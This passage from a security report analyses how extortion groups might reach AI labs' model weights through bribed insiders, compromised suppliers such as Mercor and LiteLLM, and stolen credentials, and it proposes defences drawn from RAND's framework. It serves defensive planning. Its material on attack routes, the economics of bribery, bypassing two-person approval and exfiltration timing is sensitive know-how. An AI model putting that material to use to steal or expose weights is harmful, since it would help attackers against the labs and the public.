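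TaskUs rejects the allegations, saying that it found only two employees who stole data and that the criminals also targeted other outsourcers and Coinbase's own employees. The allegations come from a lawsuit, and the plaintiffs got some of them from a former TaskUs employee, so the price and scale are uncertain. The bribery itself is much better established, because Coinbase and TaskUs both confirm that support staff took data for outside criminals. Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reported an arrest that December.

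Coinbase discovered the theft around the turn of the year, and TaskUs laid off 226 people in Indore in January 2025. A $20 million ransom demand arrived on 11 May. Paganini (2025) noted in *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt* that Coinbase had by then dismissed the staff it had caught. The dismissals stopped them from taking more but could not recover the photographs. Coinbase refused to pay and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions.

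The two sides also disagree about how long the theft went on. Coinbase dated it to December 2024, but the plaintiffs say it began in September and that the agents photographed records for about four months before anyone stopped them.

### CrowdStrike's employee

In November 2025, Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters posted pictures on Telegram of internal screens at CrowdStrike, a security company that tracks these groups for its customers. CrowdStrike said that it had fired an insider the previous month for sharing pictures of his screen, that nobody had compromised its systems, and that it had passed the case to law enforcement.

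The hackers told BleepingComputer, a security news site, that they had agreed to pay the insider $25,000 for access to CrowdStrike's network. They said he sent them session tokens, but CrowdStrike had already detected him and shut off his access, so even by their own account they got much less than they wanted. CrowdStrike's statement supports the claims that he leaked the pictures and that the company detected him early. The $25,000 figure comes only from the hackers, and their agreement to pay it doesn't show that they did.

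### How large a bribe would have to be

A simple model helps to explain why outsourced support staff are attractive recruits. Suppose that a purely self-interested person weighs the bribe, *b*, against the chance of being caught, *p*, times the loss if caught, *L*. The loss includes wages, savings and a money value for any time in prison. The person accepts when

*b* > *p* × *L*

As an illustration, a contractor who would lose $30,000 if caught, and who expects a 50% chance of being caught, would accept any bribe above $15,000. An engineer who would lose $5 million in pay and shares would, at the same odds, accept only a bribe above $2.5 million. If both can read the same file, the hackers only need to bribe the contractor.

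At the rate alleged in the Coinbase case, an agent would pass $15,000 after 75 photographs, less than a day's work at the alleged peak. The hackers could also afford the engineer's price, which is a small part of the $70 million that one ShinyHunters suspect and his associates allegedly took in. It would be harder for them to convince an engineer with so much to lose that they would pay.

In this model, people who get caught keep the bribe. If the authorities take it away, the bribe must exceed *pL*/(1 − *p*). With a 0.5 chance of being caught, this doubles the two prices to $30,000 and $5 million. If people keep the bribe, the price can't exceed their loss *L*, so even certain detection would raise the contractor's price only to $30,000. A company that relies on catching people therefore also has to make sure that those with valuable access have a lot to lose.

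The formula depends on the recruit's own estimate of the chance of being caught. If CrowdStrike's employee stood to lose $200,000, for example, $25,000 would have been worth taking only if he put that chance below 12.5%. He may have been overconfident, as people who expect to get away with something often are.

The hackers also have to find a willing insider without alerting the company. If each person they approach reports it with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the chance that ten approaches all stay secret is 0.7^10, or about 3%. This gives hackers a good reason to advertise instead, since companies can see from an advert that somebody is recruiting, but not who answered. Recruiting through colleagues, as alleged in Indore, also avoids the problem, because a recruit can judge which workmates are likely to keep quiet.

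Insiders may help for reasons other than money. Someone who resents a manager or expects to lose their job may help for little or no pay. A believer in open AI might leak a model's weights on principle. Hackers can also make threats, and the Com's record of swatting would make its threats believable. If refusing has an expected cost of $15,000 for the contractor in the example, the bribe needed can fall to zero. Once a recruit has done one small favour, the hackers can threaten to expose it and demand another.

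The model also leaves out honesty, which has the opposite effect because many people would refuse a bribe even if they were sure nobody would find out. Tidy, for example, reported the offer in a news story. The formula is therefore a poor guide to what a typical employee would do, but hackers who advertise to thousands of people are looking for the unusual few who would accept.

### Insider cases at AI labs

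On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him under the federal Wiretap Act, and he faces up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a Chinese news article.

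Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, reported that the evidence comes mainly from cameras and logs. An FBI affidavit places Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, although only executives and their assistants could reserve it. The room had no camera when the device was placed there. OpenAI installed one afterwards, and on 5 October it recorded him checking behind the television. Investigators could not recover or decrypt any files from the device's memory card, so it is unclear whether it captured a conversation.

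According to the affidavit, Alfozan asked an internal AI assistant which meeting rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met, about six weeks before the device was installed. Someone planning a meeting could have asked either question. They look suspicious mainly because of what staff found later, so a monitoring team would have had difficulty picking them out at the time.

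OpenAI said it had no indication that the arrested employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The criminal complaint did not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reported that he often spoke to a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to hire him for a new AI company in Saudi Arabia.

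In November a judge approved Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, half of it from him and the rest guaranteed by three friends, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). His lawyer's motion said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence had no grounds to assume the investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

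Anthropic has warned of people who try to become insiders by getting hired. In a filing before its shares were listed in November 2026, the company wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Companies list many possible dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic reported that applicants had already used false identities.

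The OpenAI case and Anthropic's applicants show that AI labs have to plan for hostile insiders, whoever sends them. No public information ties either case to Lapsus$, Scattered Spider or ShinyHunters, and no one has alleged that an extortion group paid Alfozan.

### Giving fewer people access

The most direct remedy is to reduce the number of people who could sell something valuable. A smaller group gives hackers fewer chances to find a willing recruit. The company can also fill that group with people who all have more to lose than the contractor in the example.

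OpenAI staff have complained about how widely information was available inside the company. According to five people cited by AsiaOne, OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI says the repository does not contain the weights and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate places with strict controls. If so, a bribed engineer could have revealed a great deal about how OpenAI builds its models without being able to copy one.

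Some labs also restrict movement inside their buildings. Constantin reported that most Meta staff cannot enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI has put up turnstiles and closed off parts of its offices. These barriers would make it harder to plant a recorder, but they would not stop an employee who is allowed in.

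Restricting access slows people down. Researchers who cannot read each other's work may repeat it, and an engineer who needs a file at night may have to wait until morning. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". But in August 2026, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security, according to one of the people in AsiaOne's report.

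Support agents need to see customer records, but a support centre can open each record only while that customer has a request assigned to the agent, and hide the fields the agent doesn't need. An agent could then photograph only the records that came up in their normal work. Similarly, an AI lab can let researchers run a model and study its answers without letting them read the files that contain its weights.

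### Requiring two people to approve

Under two-person approval, one employee requests a sensitive action, such as copying a protected file, and the system carries it out only after a second employee agrees. The two must use separate accounts, and the system must prevent either of them from changing the rule alone. A hacker who has bribed one of them still needs to bribe or deceive the other.

In the bribery model, needing a second contractor doubles the price, from $15,000 to $30,000, but it reduces the hackers' chance of recruiting without being reported by much more. Suppose that 5% of people would accept a bribe, 30% would report it and the rest would ignore it, and that any report ends the attempt. The chance that the hackers find one recruit before somebody reports them is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30), or about 14%. If they need two recruits and must find each separately, the chance falls to about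 2%.

These numbers are again illustrative, and they assume that the two people decide independently, which close colleagues may not do. If the plaintiffs in the Coinbase case are right that agents recruited their workmates and even their managers, requiring a second approval from the same team would have given little protection. An approver from another team is safer, preferably one from another employer when the first person is a contractor.

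An approver who receives forty requests a day, nearly all legitimate, may also tire and begin to accept them without reading them. Companies therefore have to reserve the rule for rare and serious actions, and show the approver exactly what will be copied and where it will go. They also need an emergency procedure that an insider cannot use to get around the rule. Requiring approval does not stop an employee from photographing what is already on the screen.

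### Vetting and monitoring staff

Vetting works best against applicants who use false identities, the problem that Anthropic describes. A company can expose them by checking identity documents, speaking to former employers and meeting applicants in person. Vetting is weaker against bribery, because the employee was probably honest when the company checked them. Debts or threats may arise years later, so a single check at hiring goes out of date.

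*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research. It lists vetting adapted to sensitive AI access among the areas that AI labs and governments should improve. Participants did not rate vetting among the ten most important areas, but they did include two hardware measures that protect the weights. This order seems reasonable, because a lab can limit what any one person is able to take even when it can't be sure whom to trust.

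Monitoring has worked better in these cases, although it tends to catch insiders late. CrowdStrike caught its employee before the hackers could use the access they say they bought. Coinbase noticed improper access by support staff, but only after they had copied tens of thousands of records. Taking a photograph with a phone leaves no trace in the company's systems, but opening the records does. An agent who opens 200 in a day should stand out if the company compares that number with the cases it assigned.

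False alarms are a serious problem. If a lab has 5,000 employees and its system wrongly flags 1% of them each month, investigators have to look into 50 innocent people, perhaps to find one insider or none. Anthropic says it combines strict vetting and access controls with monitoring for insider risk. It has hired people from US intelligence agencies for that work, much of which will presumably involve investigating innocent employees.

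Staff who feel treated as suspects may also become less willing to help their employer. TaskUs says it found two thieves in Indore, yet 226 people lost their jobs. A worker who saw that might reasonably decide never to report an approach from a stranger. In the earlier example, if each person's chance of reporting an approach fell from 30% to 10%, the chance that ten approaches all stay secret would rise from about 3% to 35%.

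A company can help prevent this fairly cheaply by telling employees and contractors what a recruitment message looks like, promising not to punish anyone for reporting one, and paying a reward for genuine reports. It should also accept reports from people who have already taken a first payment, because they may be looking for a way out. A reward of $15,000 would match the contractor's price in the example and carry no risk of prison, though some people would make up recruitment attempts to collect it.

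## Have they reached AI companies through suppliers?

The agents who photographed Coinbase's customer records worked for TaskUs, an outside firm. Attackers have exploited suppliers' access for years, often without bribing anyone. In spring 2026, hackers breached a company that helps leading AI labs train their models, and a separate group of outsiders used a restricted Anthropic model through a supplier's systems. Nobody has reported a theft of model weights in either incident.

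### Okta and its outsourcer

Okta's support staff can open parts of many customers' login systems. In January 2022 some of them worked for Sitel, an outsourcing company. Attackers entered Sitel's network around 16 January and took remote control of a support engineer's computer. The engineer had already logged in to Okta's tools, so the attackers did not need to log in themselves. Okta (2022) compared this to a stranger sitting down at a computer left unattended in a coffee shop.

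Okta got its first warning late on 20 January, when someone tried to add a password to the engineer's Okta account from a new location. The engineer did not accept the MFA request, and Okta suspended the account 70 minutes after the alert. Okta told Sitel what it knew on 21 January. Sitel's forensic investigators dated their report 10 March, but on 17 March Sitel sent Okta only a summary. Five days later, Lapsus$ posted screenshots of Okta's internal tools, which the summary had left out. Okta received the full report about nine hours after the post.

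At first, Okta could not tell which customers the attackers had looked at, so it counted everyone whose account any Sitel engineer had opened over five days. That came to 366 customers, or about 2.5% of the total. The final investigation, which Okta (2022) published in April, found that the attackers had controlled one computer for 25 minutes and opened two customers' accounts, but failed to reset any passwords or MFA settings. Okta hired the investigators and had an interest in a favorable result, but it also gave the 366 customers the forensic report and the relevant access logs so they could check the findings.

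Support engineers at Sitel could not create or delete users, download customer databases or read Okta's source code. The attackers probably achieved so little because of those limits and the short time they had.

The Cyber Safety Review Board called this a "creative three-stage supply chain attack". A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through another company or product that the victim relies on. Here the attackers went through Sitel to reach Okta, and the Board concluded that their real targets were Okta's customers.

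Outsourcers attract attackers because one outsourcer may have access to many clients. The Board found that some clients had not included outsourcers in their security planning, even though the outsourcers' staff could reach sensitive systems. Many outsourced staff went through different hiring and risk checks from the clients' own employees. After the attacks, some companies took the work back in-house. Those that kept their outsourcers found it hard to check whether the outsourcers' security was good enough, and most contracts did not make clear who had to do what during an incident. In a survey that the Board cites, only 34% of respondents believed that a supplier would tell them about a breach.

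### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts to produce material that AI labs use to train their models. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. To do this work, Mercor has to know something about what each lab wants its models to learn, which the labs normally keep secret from each other.

The attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a free tool that checks software for security flaws. A group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy and used it to steal a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. The group then used those credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM in the public store where programmers normally download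 it. Any computer that installed one of them sent its stored passwords and keys to the attackers.

The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes in late March 2026. The Next Web dates this to 27 March, while TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* gives 24 March. LiteLLM had about 97 million downloads a month at the time, or roughly 90,000 every 40 minutes on average. Many of those would have been for older, safe versions, but the figure is a rough guide to how far a short attack on popular software can spread.

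TeamPCP emerged in late 2025 and has put malicious code into hundreds of open-source tools (Krebs, 2026, *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*). Each theft helps the group carry out the next, because the victims include programmers who publish their own tools. Police arrested two young Australians in August, who face a combined 14 charges over their alleged roles. According to the FBI, criminals later extorted some of the affected businesses (Vicens, 2026, *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking*).

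Mercor has confirmed much less than the hackers have claimed. According to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026), the company said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM, had moved promptly to contain the incident and had outside investigators working on it. It did not answer Nolan's specific questions about Lapsus$.

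Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include Slack data, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, breaks the total down into 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents.

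The Next Web also presents the four terabytes as Mercor's own finding, but Nolan attributes the figure to the hackers and quotes no number from Mercor, so it is safer to treat it as the hackers' claim. The samples are fair evidence that Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's data, but weak evidence of how much. Even if the total is right, nearly three-quarters of it would be interviews and identity documents, which matter a great deal to the people in them but would not show a rival how to train a model.

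It is also unclear how the data got from one group to the other. Researchers at the security firm Wiz believe that TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, so TeamPCP may have passed on the credentials it collected. The name "Lapsus$" is weak evidence that anyone from the 2022 group took part.

### How the AI labs reacted

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to The Next Web, which was following a report in *Wired*. Meta made no public statement. OpenAI said it was investigating but continued its projects with Mercor. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was also investigating, although Anthropic had not commented publicly by 4 April.

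The labs apparently worried most that the breach had exposed how they choose and label training data. A competitor that learned this could save time and money but would still have to train a model. A firm that supplies training data has no obvious need for a copy of the weights, and nobody has reported that Mercor held one.

Mercor also faced a lawsuit over the personal data, including Social Security numbers, of more than 40,000 people. But by July, it was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value the previous October, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). According to the article's headline, the breach "cost it Meta", but the article still lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. AI labs may have few good alternatives to a supplier of this kind, which weakens any threat to leave.

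TeamPCP may have reached at least one lab more directly. *Shai-Hulud hackers* (Cluley, 2026) names OpenAI as a victim of the group's wider campaign. Victims of this type of attack may have lost anything from the contents of one programmer's laptop to the keys to their main systems, so OpenAI's inclusion does not by itself show that the hackers got close to accessing its models.

### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

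Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. In tests, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software and written working exploits for some of them. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology companies and about 40 other organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool.

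Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day of the announcement. Its source was a person familiar with the matter who feared reprisal. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the group supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that the access was real. The group's members used a private channel on the chat service Discord to gather information about unreleased AI models.

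According to The Next Web, the group guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models, and appears to have had help from someone working for one of Anthropic's contractors. Some reports say that the group knew the pattern from the Mercor leak. The Next Web does not mention that connection, and neither does Anthropic in the statement it quotes. If the connection is real, an ordinary technical detail from one supplier's files helped outsiders misuse another supplier's access two weeks later.

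The contractor's access was probably more important than guessing the address. Anyone who knows a model's address can send it a request, but a well-designed server also checks who is sending the request and whether that person may use the model. Either the group used an account that had permission to use Mythos Preview, or the supplier's system let anyone with an account use any model whose address they knew. The published reports don't establish which happened.

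Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the supplier's environment. Anthropic does not appear to have published fuller findings since that early statement.

The group said it was acting out of curiosity, and nobody has linked its members to Lapsus$, Scattered Spider or ShinyHunters. But no one has independently verified what they did with the model, which they had for up to two weeks before Bloomberg's report. An extortion group with the same access could have used that time to look for flaws in a victim's software.

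Nobody has reported that the group saw the weight files, and copying them would have been much harder. The model stayed on servers that Anthropic or its supplier controlled, so Anthropic could cut the group off. The case is good evidence that a lab can lose control over who uses a dangerous model even if nobody steals the weights.

### Limiting what a supplier can reach

After its breach, Okta dropped Sitel and further restricted what each support engineer could see. It also took over management of every outside device that could access its support tools, which lets it investigate those devices directly if there is another breach, without waiting two months for a supplier's report.

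An AI lab can do the same for contractors who test its models. It can give each contractor a personal account with a security key, list the models the account may use, and refuse everything else by default. Someone who guessed the right address would then get only an error message. The lab can also set an alert for any contractor who tries a model outside their project. A contractor could still share their access, but the lab would know whose account was used.

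These controls would have done little to protect the information at Mercor, because the labs had already sent it there. The only sure way to protect data from a supplier's mistakes is to send less of it. A lab can also ask the supplier to delete material when a project ends, or divide a project among suppliers so that none sees all of it.

Dividing the work among suppliers raises the chance of losing some of it. Suppose that each supplier has a 5% chance of a serious breach each year, independently of the others. A lab with one supplier has a 5% chance of losing everything it sent. If it divides the same material equally among five suppliers, the chance of losing at least a fifth rises to 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, but the chance of losing everything becomes tiny. The expected loss by volume is the same in both cases, so dividing the work is sensible only if the whole is worth much more to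 a thief than its parts, as may well be true of a training method. The suppliers' risks also aren't independent if they all use the same open-source library.

### Cancelling exposed credentials

LiteLLM suffered a second attack in October 2026, which started with a key the company knew it had exposed. On 27 May, someone there had published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company quickly noticed, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it, and an attacker used it on 10 October.

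*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains how one forgotten key led to a malicious release. The tool held an access token for the account that owned all of LiteLLM's code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. GitHub does not require a second factor when someone uses this kind of token. The attacker used it to obtain more tokens, including those of two engineers.

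LiteLLM normally required one engineer to start a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve it. It had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could release a new version together. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

Two-person approval failed here because one outsider controlled both accounts. The stricter rule might not have helped, since Wang acknowledges that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove it. This is a good reason for AI labs to require a physical device for each approval of a sensitive action, and to prevent any single account from turning that requirement off.

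The malicious version of LiteLLM was available for about two hours on 21 October and had around 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within four and a half hours of publishing it, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use stolen cloud accounts to run AI services at the victim's expense. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and no organisation had confirmed a related breach by late October.

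Credentials from the March attack kept working for much longer. TechRadar reported in August that two security firms had counted more than 2,500 affected organisations. The researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys and found they still worked, even though the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them.

A company can reduce its reliance on people remembering to cancel keys by making them expire automatically. Suppose that a key lasts for a time *T*, a thief steals it at a random point in its life and then tries it after a delay *d*. If *d* is shorter than *T*, the chance that the key still works is

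1 − *d*/*T*

Four hours after it is stolen, a key that lasts 90 days will still work 99.8% of the time. A 12-hour key will work 67% of the time, and a one-hour key never will. Replacing keys every three months would have stopped anyone from using the March credentials in August, and LiteLLM's exposed master key would have expired before October. But it would have made almost no difference to an attacker who tests stolen keys on the same day. Very short-lived keys need a system that issues new ones automatically, which becomes a target itself. An intruder who is still on the computer can also steal each new key as it arrives.

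### Pinning software versions

Many companies let their systems install the newest version of a library automatically. A company can instead pin the library, which means specifying one exact version and checking the file's digital fingerprint before installing it. If attackers publish a malicious new version, the pinned system won't install it.

Mercor says the March attack affected it, so at least one of its systems presumably downloaded a malicious version of LiteLLM during those 40 minutes. A system pinned to a specific version would not have done so unless someone happened to be updating it then. LiteLLM could also have protected itself by pinning Trivy, since its systems had automatically downloaded the altered copy.

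The October figures suggest that many users pin their versions. At March's average rate, LiteLLM would have had about 270,000 downloads in two hours, so the 49,000 downloads of the malicious version would be less than a fifth of the total. The comparison is rough because demand varies by time of day and may have changed since March, and because one automated system can download the same file many times.

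Pinned software still needs updates, and delaying them leaves known flaws open for longer. A reasonable compromise is to wait several days before installing ordinary new versions and to let staff approve urgent security fixes individually. Even a one-day delay would have avoided both malicious releases of LiteLLM. Waiting would not help against malicious code that stays hidden for months, and it depends on somebody else examining new versions in the meantime. The pins must also cover the libraries that each library uses, and build and security tools such as Trivy.

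### What contracts can require

The Review Board recommended that companies hold outsourcers to the same security standards as their own staff and write those standards into contracts. These could cover strong authentication, staff training, data handling and device management. The Board suggested that outsourced staff use the client's hardware for the most sensitive work. It also wanted clients and outsourcers to write incident plans together and practise them.

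Okta waited 55 days after alerting Sitel to get even a summary, which suggests that reporting deadlines deserve particular attention. A contract could require the supplier to send its first findings and the original logs within three days, so that the client can begin its own investigation. An AI lab's contract could also require the supplier to list which of the lab's data it holds, because the lab needs to know what the supplier had to work out what a thief might have taken.

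Contracts are less useful when the supplier has a reason to hide a breach or the client depends on the supplier too much to leave. A supplier that expects to lose its largest customer may delay reporting a breach, so a client should prefer controls it can check itself, such as its own devices and logs. A contract also binds only the companies that sign it. A lab could have demanded prompt reports from Mercor, but it would normally have no agreement with the maintainers of a free software library that Mercor uses, or of the free scanner those maintainers use. The lab can still require its suppliers to pin their software versions and to keep its data away from computers where they install new tools.

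## What separates a stolen login from a copy of the weights?

An intruder who gets into an AI lab through a help desk, a bribed employee or a supplier usually starts with one person's access, and most people at a lab cannot read the weights. To steal a copy, the intruder has to find an account or machine that can read them, then move a very large file out of the lab before anyone stops the transfer.

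### Where a lab keeps its weights

A leading model's weights exist in many places. During training, the chips hold the weights in memory, and the training software regularly saves snapshots so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. The lab keeps the finished weights in storage and loads copies into the memory of every group of servers that runs the model for users.

The research organisation RAND (2024) lists five settings in which a lab must protect weights: training, research on finished models, the lab's internal use, the public service, and installations that a customer runs on its own machines. In the last setting, the lab depends on the customer's security. There may also be copies that nobody guards, such as old snapshots, backups or a file that a researcher copied temporarily and forgot. Uber once lost user data because attackers found backups in a less secure part of its systems.

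Weights are easier to guard than a lab's research methods, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. But a thief can use stolen weights much sooner. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen training method is valuable only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, while a thief with a weight file can run the model without further research.

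### From a staff account to the weights

Suppose an intruder has taken over a recruiter's account at a lab. The account gives access to email, chat and shared documents, but not to the systems that hold the weights. The intruder can search the documents for an administrator's password, as Lapsus$ did elsewhere, or call the help desk again and pretend to be an engineer.

At a well-defended lab, an engineer's password would not be enough to copy the weights. RAND recommends that labs keep weights on servers, never on laptops, and that staff reach them only through the internal network. It also recommends that staff touch a hardware security key for each sensitive action, or at least whenever about a minute has passed since the last check. Requiring the key makes a stolen session token much less useful.

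The lab also encrypts the stored files and keeps the decryption keys in a separate system, so an intruder who copies a file without its key gets nothing usable. But the servers that run the model need the decrypted weights, so an intruder who controls one of those servers may be able to read the weights from its memory.

A stronger barrier is to prevent even authorised staff from reading the files. Most researchers need to run a model, test it or adjust it, and software can do this without handing over the weights. The software has to be written carefully, because a thief could use even a function that returns one weight at a time to copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly. RAND noted in 2024 that many existing research tools, including popular ones for debugging, gave their users full access to the weights.

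For work that needs more freedom, RAND suggests a server that runs any code but releases very little data, or a room with an isolated network where nobody may bring in or remove a storage device. It would let at most 100 people use the restricted server and 50 use the isolated room. Only 20 could make full copies of the weights, and each copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive.

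RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the lab cut access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical. Software that lets researchers run a model without being able to read its files makes the disagreement less important, because those researchers are much less of a risk than ones who can read the files.

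Exceptions can undo much of this work. Several experts told RAND that even heavily protected companies may give a few people, for example in technical operations or the legal department, emergency access to everything. Some of these people are not very technical, which makes them good targets for a group that specialises in deceiving people over the phone.

### RAND's classes of attacker

The number of these barriers a lab needs depends on who is trying to get past them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 report that contains these recommendations, draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. It sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", or OC.

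| Class | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
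| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The figures describe a single operation, so a group's class can change from one operation to the next. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still used these definitions in 2026.

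RAND pairs each class with a security level, or SL. A lab at SL3, for example, can probably stop attacks from OC3 and below. At SL1, a company uses ordinary commercial security products and login codes from texts or apps. SL2 adds hardware keys, guarded data centres and outside testing. SL3 adds the limits on who can read or copy the weights, a programme to detect insiders and a second independent layer of defence. SL4 requires four independent layers and SL5 requires eight. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

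The report also lists 38 routes by which an attacker might get closer to the weights, ranging from out-of-date software to a military takeover of the building. The experts estimated how likely an attacker in each class was to succeed by each route. These are their estimates for some of the routes that matter most here:

| Route | OC2 | OC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 60–80% | Over 80% |
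| Using exposed credentials | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Gaining more access after getting in | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Bribing or persuading staff | Up to 20% | 60–80% |
| Threatening staff | Up to 20% | 60–80% |
| Tampering with software the lab builds on | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Using a previously unknown software flaw | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Finding a less secure copy | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Going through a supplier that holds information | Up to 20% | 20–40% |
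| Using a weaker login route, such as account recovery | Up to 20% | 20–40% |

These are the chances that an attack brings the attacker closer to the weights, and many barriers may remain before the attacker can steal them. The experts also assumed that the victim was an average technology company at SL1, so the chances against a leading lab should be lower. But each figure is for one operation, and a lab may face many. If an operation has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

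The estimates for suppliers and account recovery look low, considering what these groups did to Coinbase and to company help desks. Part of the reason is how RAND sorts the cases. A call that deceives a help desk can also count as social engineering, for which the OC3 estimate is over 80%, and RAND puts the Okta breach under services that the victim uses, where the estimate is 60–80%. A lab that looked only at the last two rows of the table would probably spend too little on securing help desks and outsourcers.

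### Which class these groups belong to

Lapsus$ had 8 to 10 known members in April 2022, close to the ten people in RAND's description of OC3, and it kept attacking large companies for months. These groups also recruit insiders, a method that RAND's experts thought would rarely work for an OC2 attacker. They may also have plenty of money. The $70 million that one ShinyHunters suspect and his associates allegedly received would pay for 70 operations at the top of the OC3 budget. RAND includes world-famous criminal hacking groups in OC3 and cites Lapsus$ as an example of successful social engineering.

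However, ten people, some of them teenagers, are not necessarily ten experienced professionals. The Cyber Safety Review Board estimated that an attack of this kind cost only a few thousand dollars to start, which is an OC2 budget. In the attacks the Board studied, researchers did not see any use of previously unknown flaws, which RAND's experts expected the best OC3 attackers to manage more often than not. The quick, poorly planned thefts the Board described also look more like OC2.

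The groups may have gone without previously unknown flaws more because they didn't need them than because they couldn't get them. RAND reports market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for such a flaw, so a group with $70 million could buy 28 of the most expensive. Phone calls and stolen passwords were cheaper and worked. But using a flaw well inside an unfamiliar system is harder than buying one, and there is little public evidence that these groups could do it in 2022.

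Teenage extortion groups probably fit best at the lower end of OC3. Many of their ordinary thefts are OC2 operations, but a lab has to plan for a group that wants the weights enough to spend months and a lot of money on them. Insiders are the most important consideration. RAND puts insiders in OC3 and warns that SL2 does not protect against them, so a lab that treated these groups as OC2 could meet its target and still have no good defence against a bribed engineer.

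This choice greatly affects the lab's work. RAND treats a route as feasible if the estimated chance of success is above 20%, which makes 15 of the 38 routes feasible for OC2 attackers and 29 for OC3 attackers. Some of the extra 14, such as breaking into an employee's home to reach a laptop, are not typical of these groups. RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies attackers, and these groups' skills are unusually uneven. They are excellent at deceiving people but have shown much less skill with well-protected machines. A lab worried mainly about these groups could sensibly begin with the parts of SL3 that deal with staff, suppliers and copying.

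### How long the copying takes

An intruder who reaches a readable copy still has to transfer it out of the lab's network. Labs don't usually publish the size of their leading models, so suppose a model has two trillion weights and stores each as one byte. The file is then 2 terabytes. Sending it takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) a second, or about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second.

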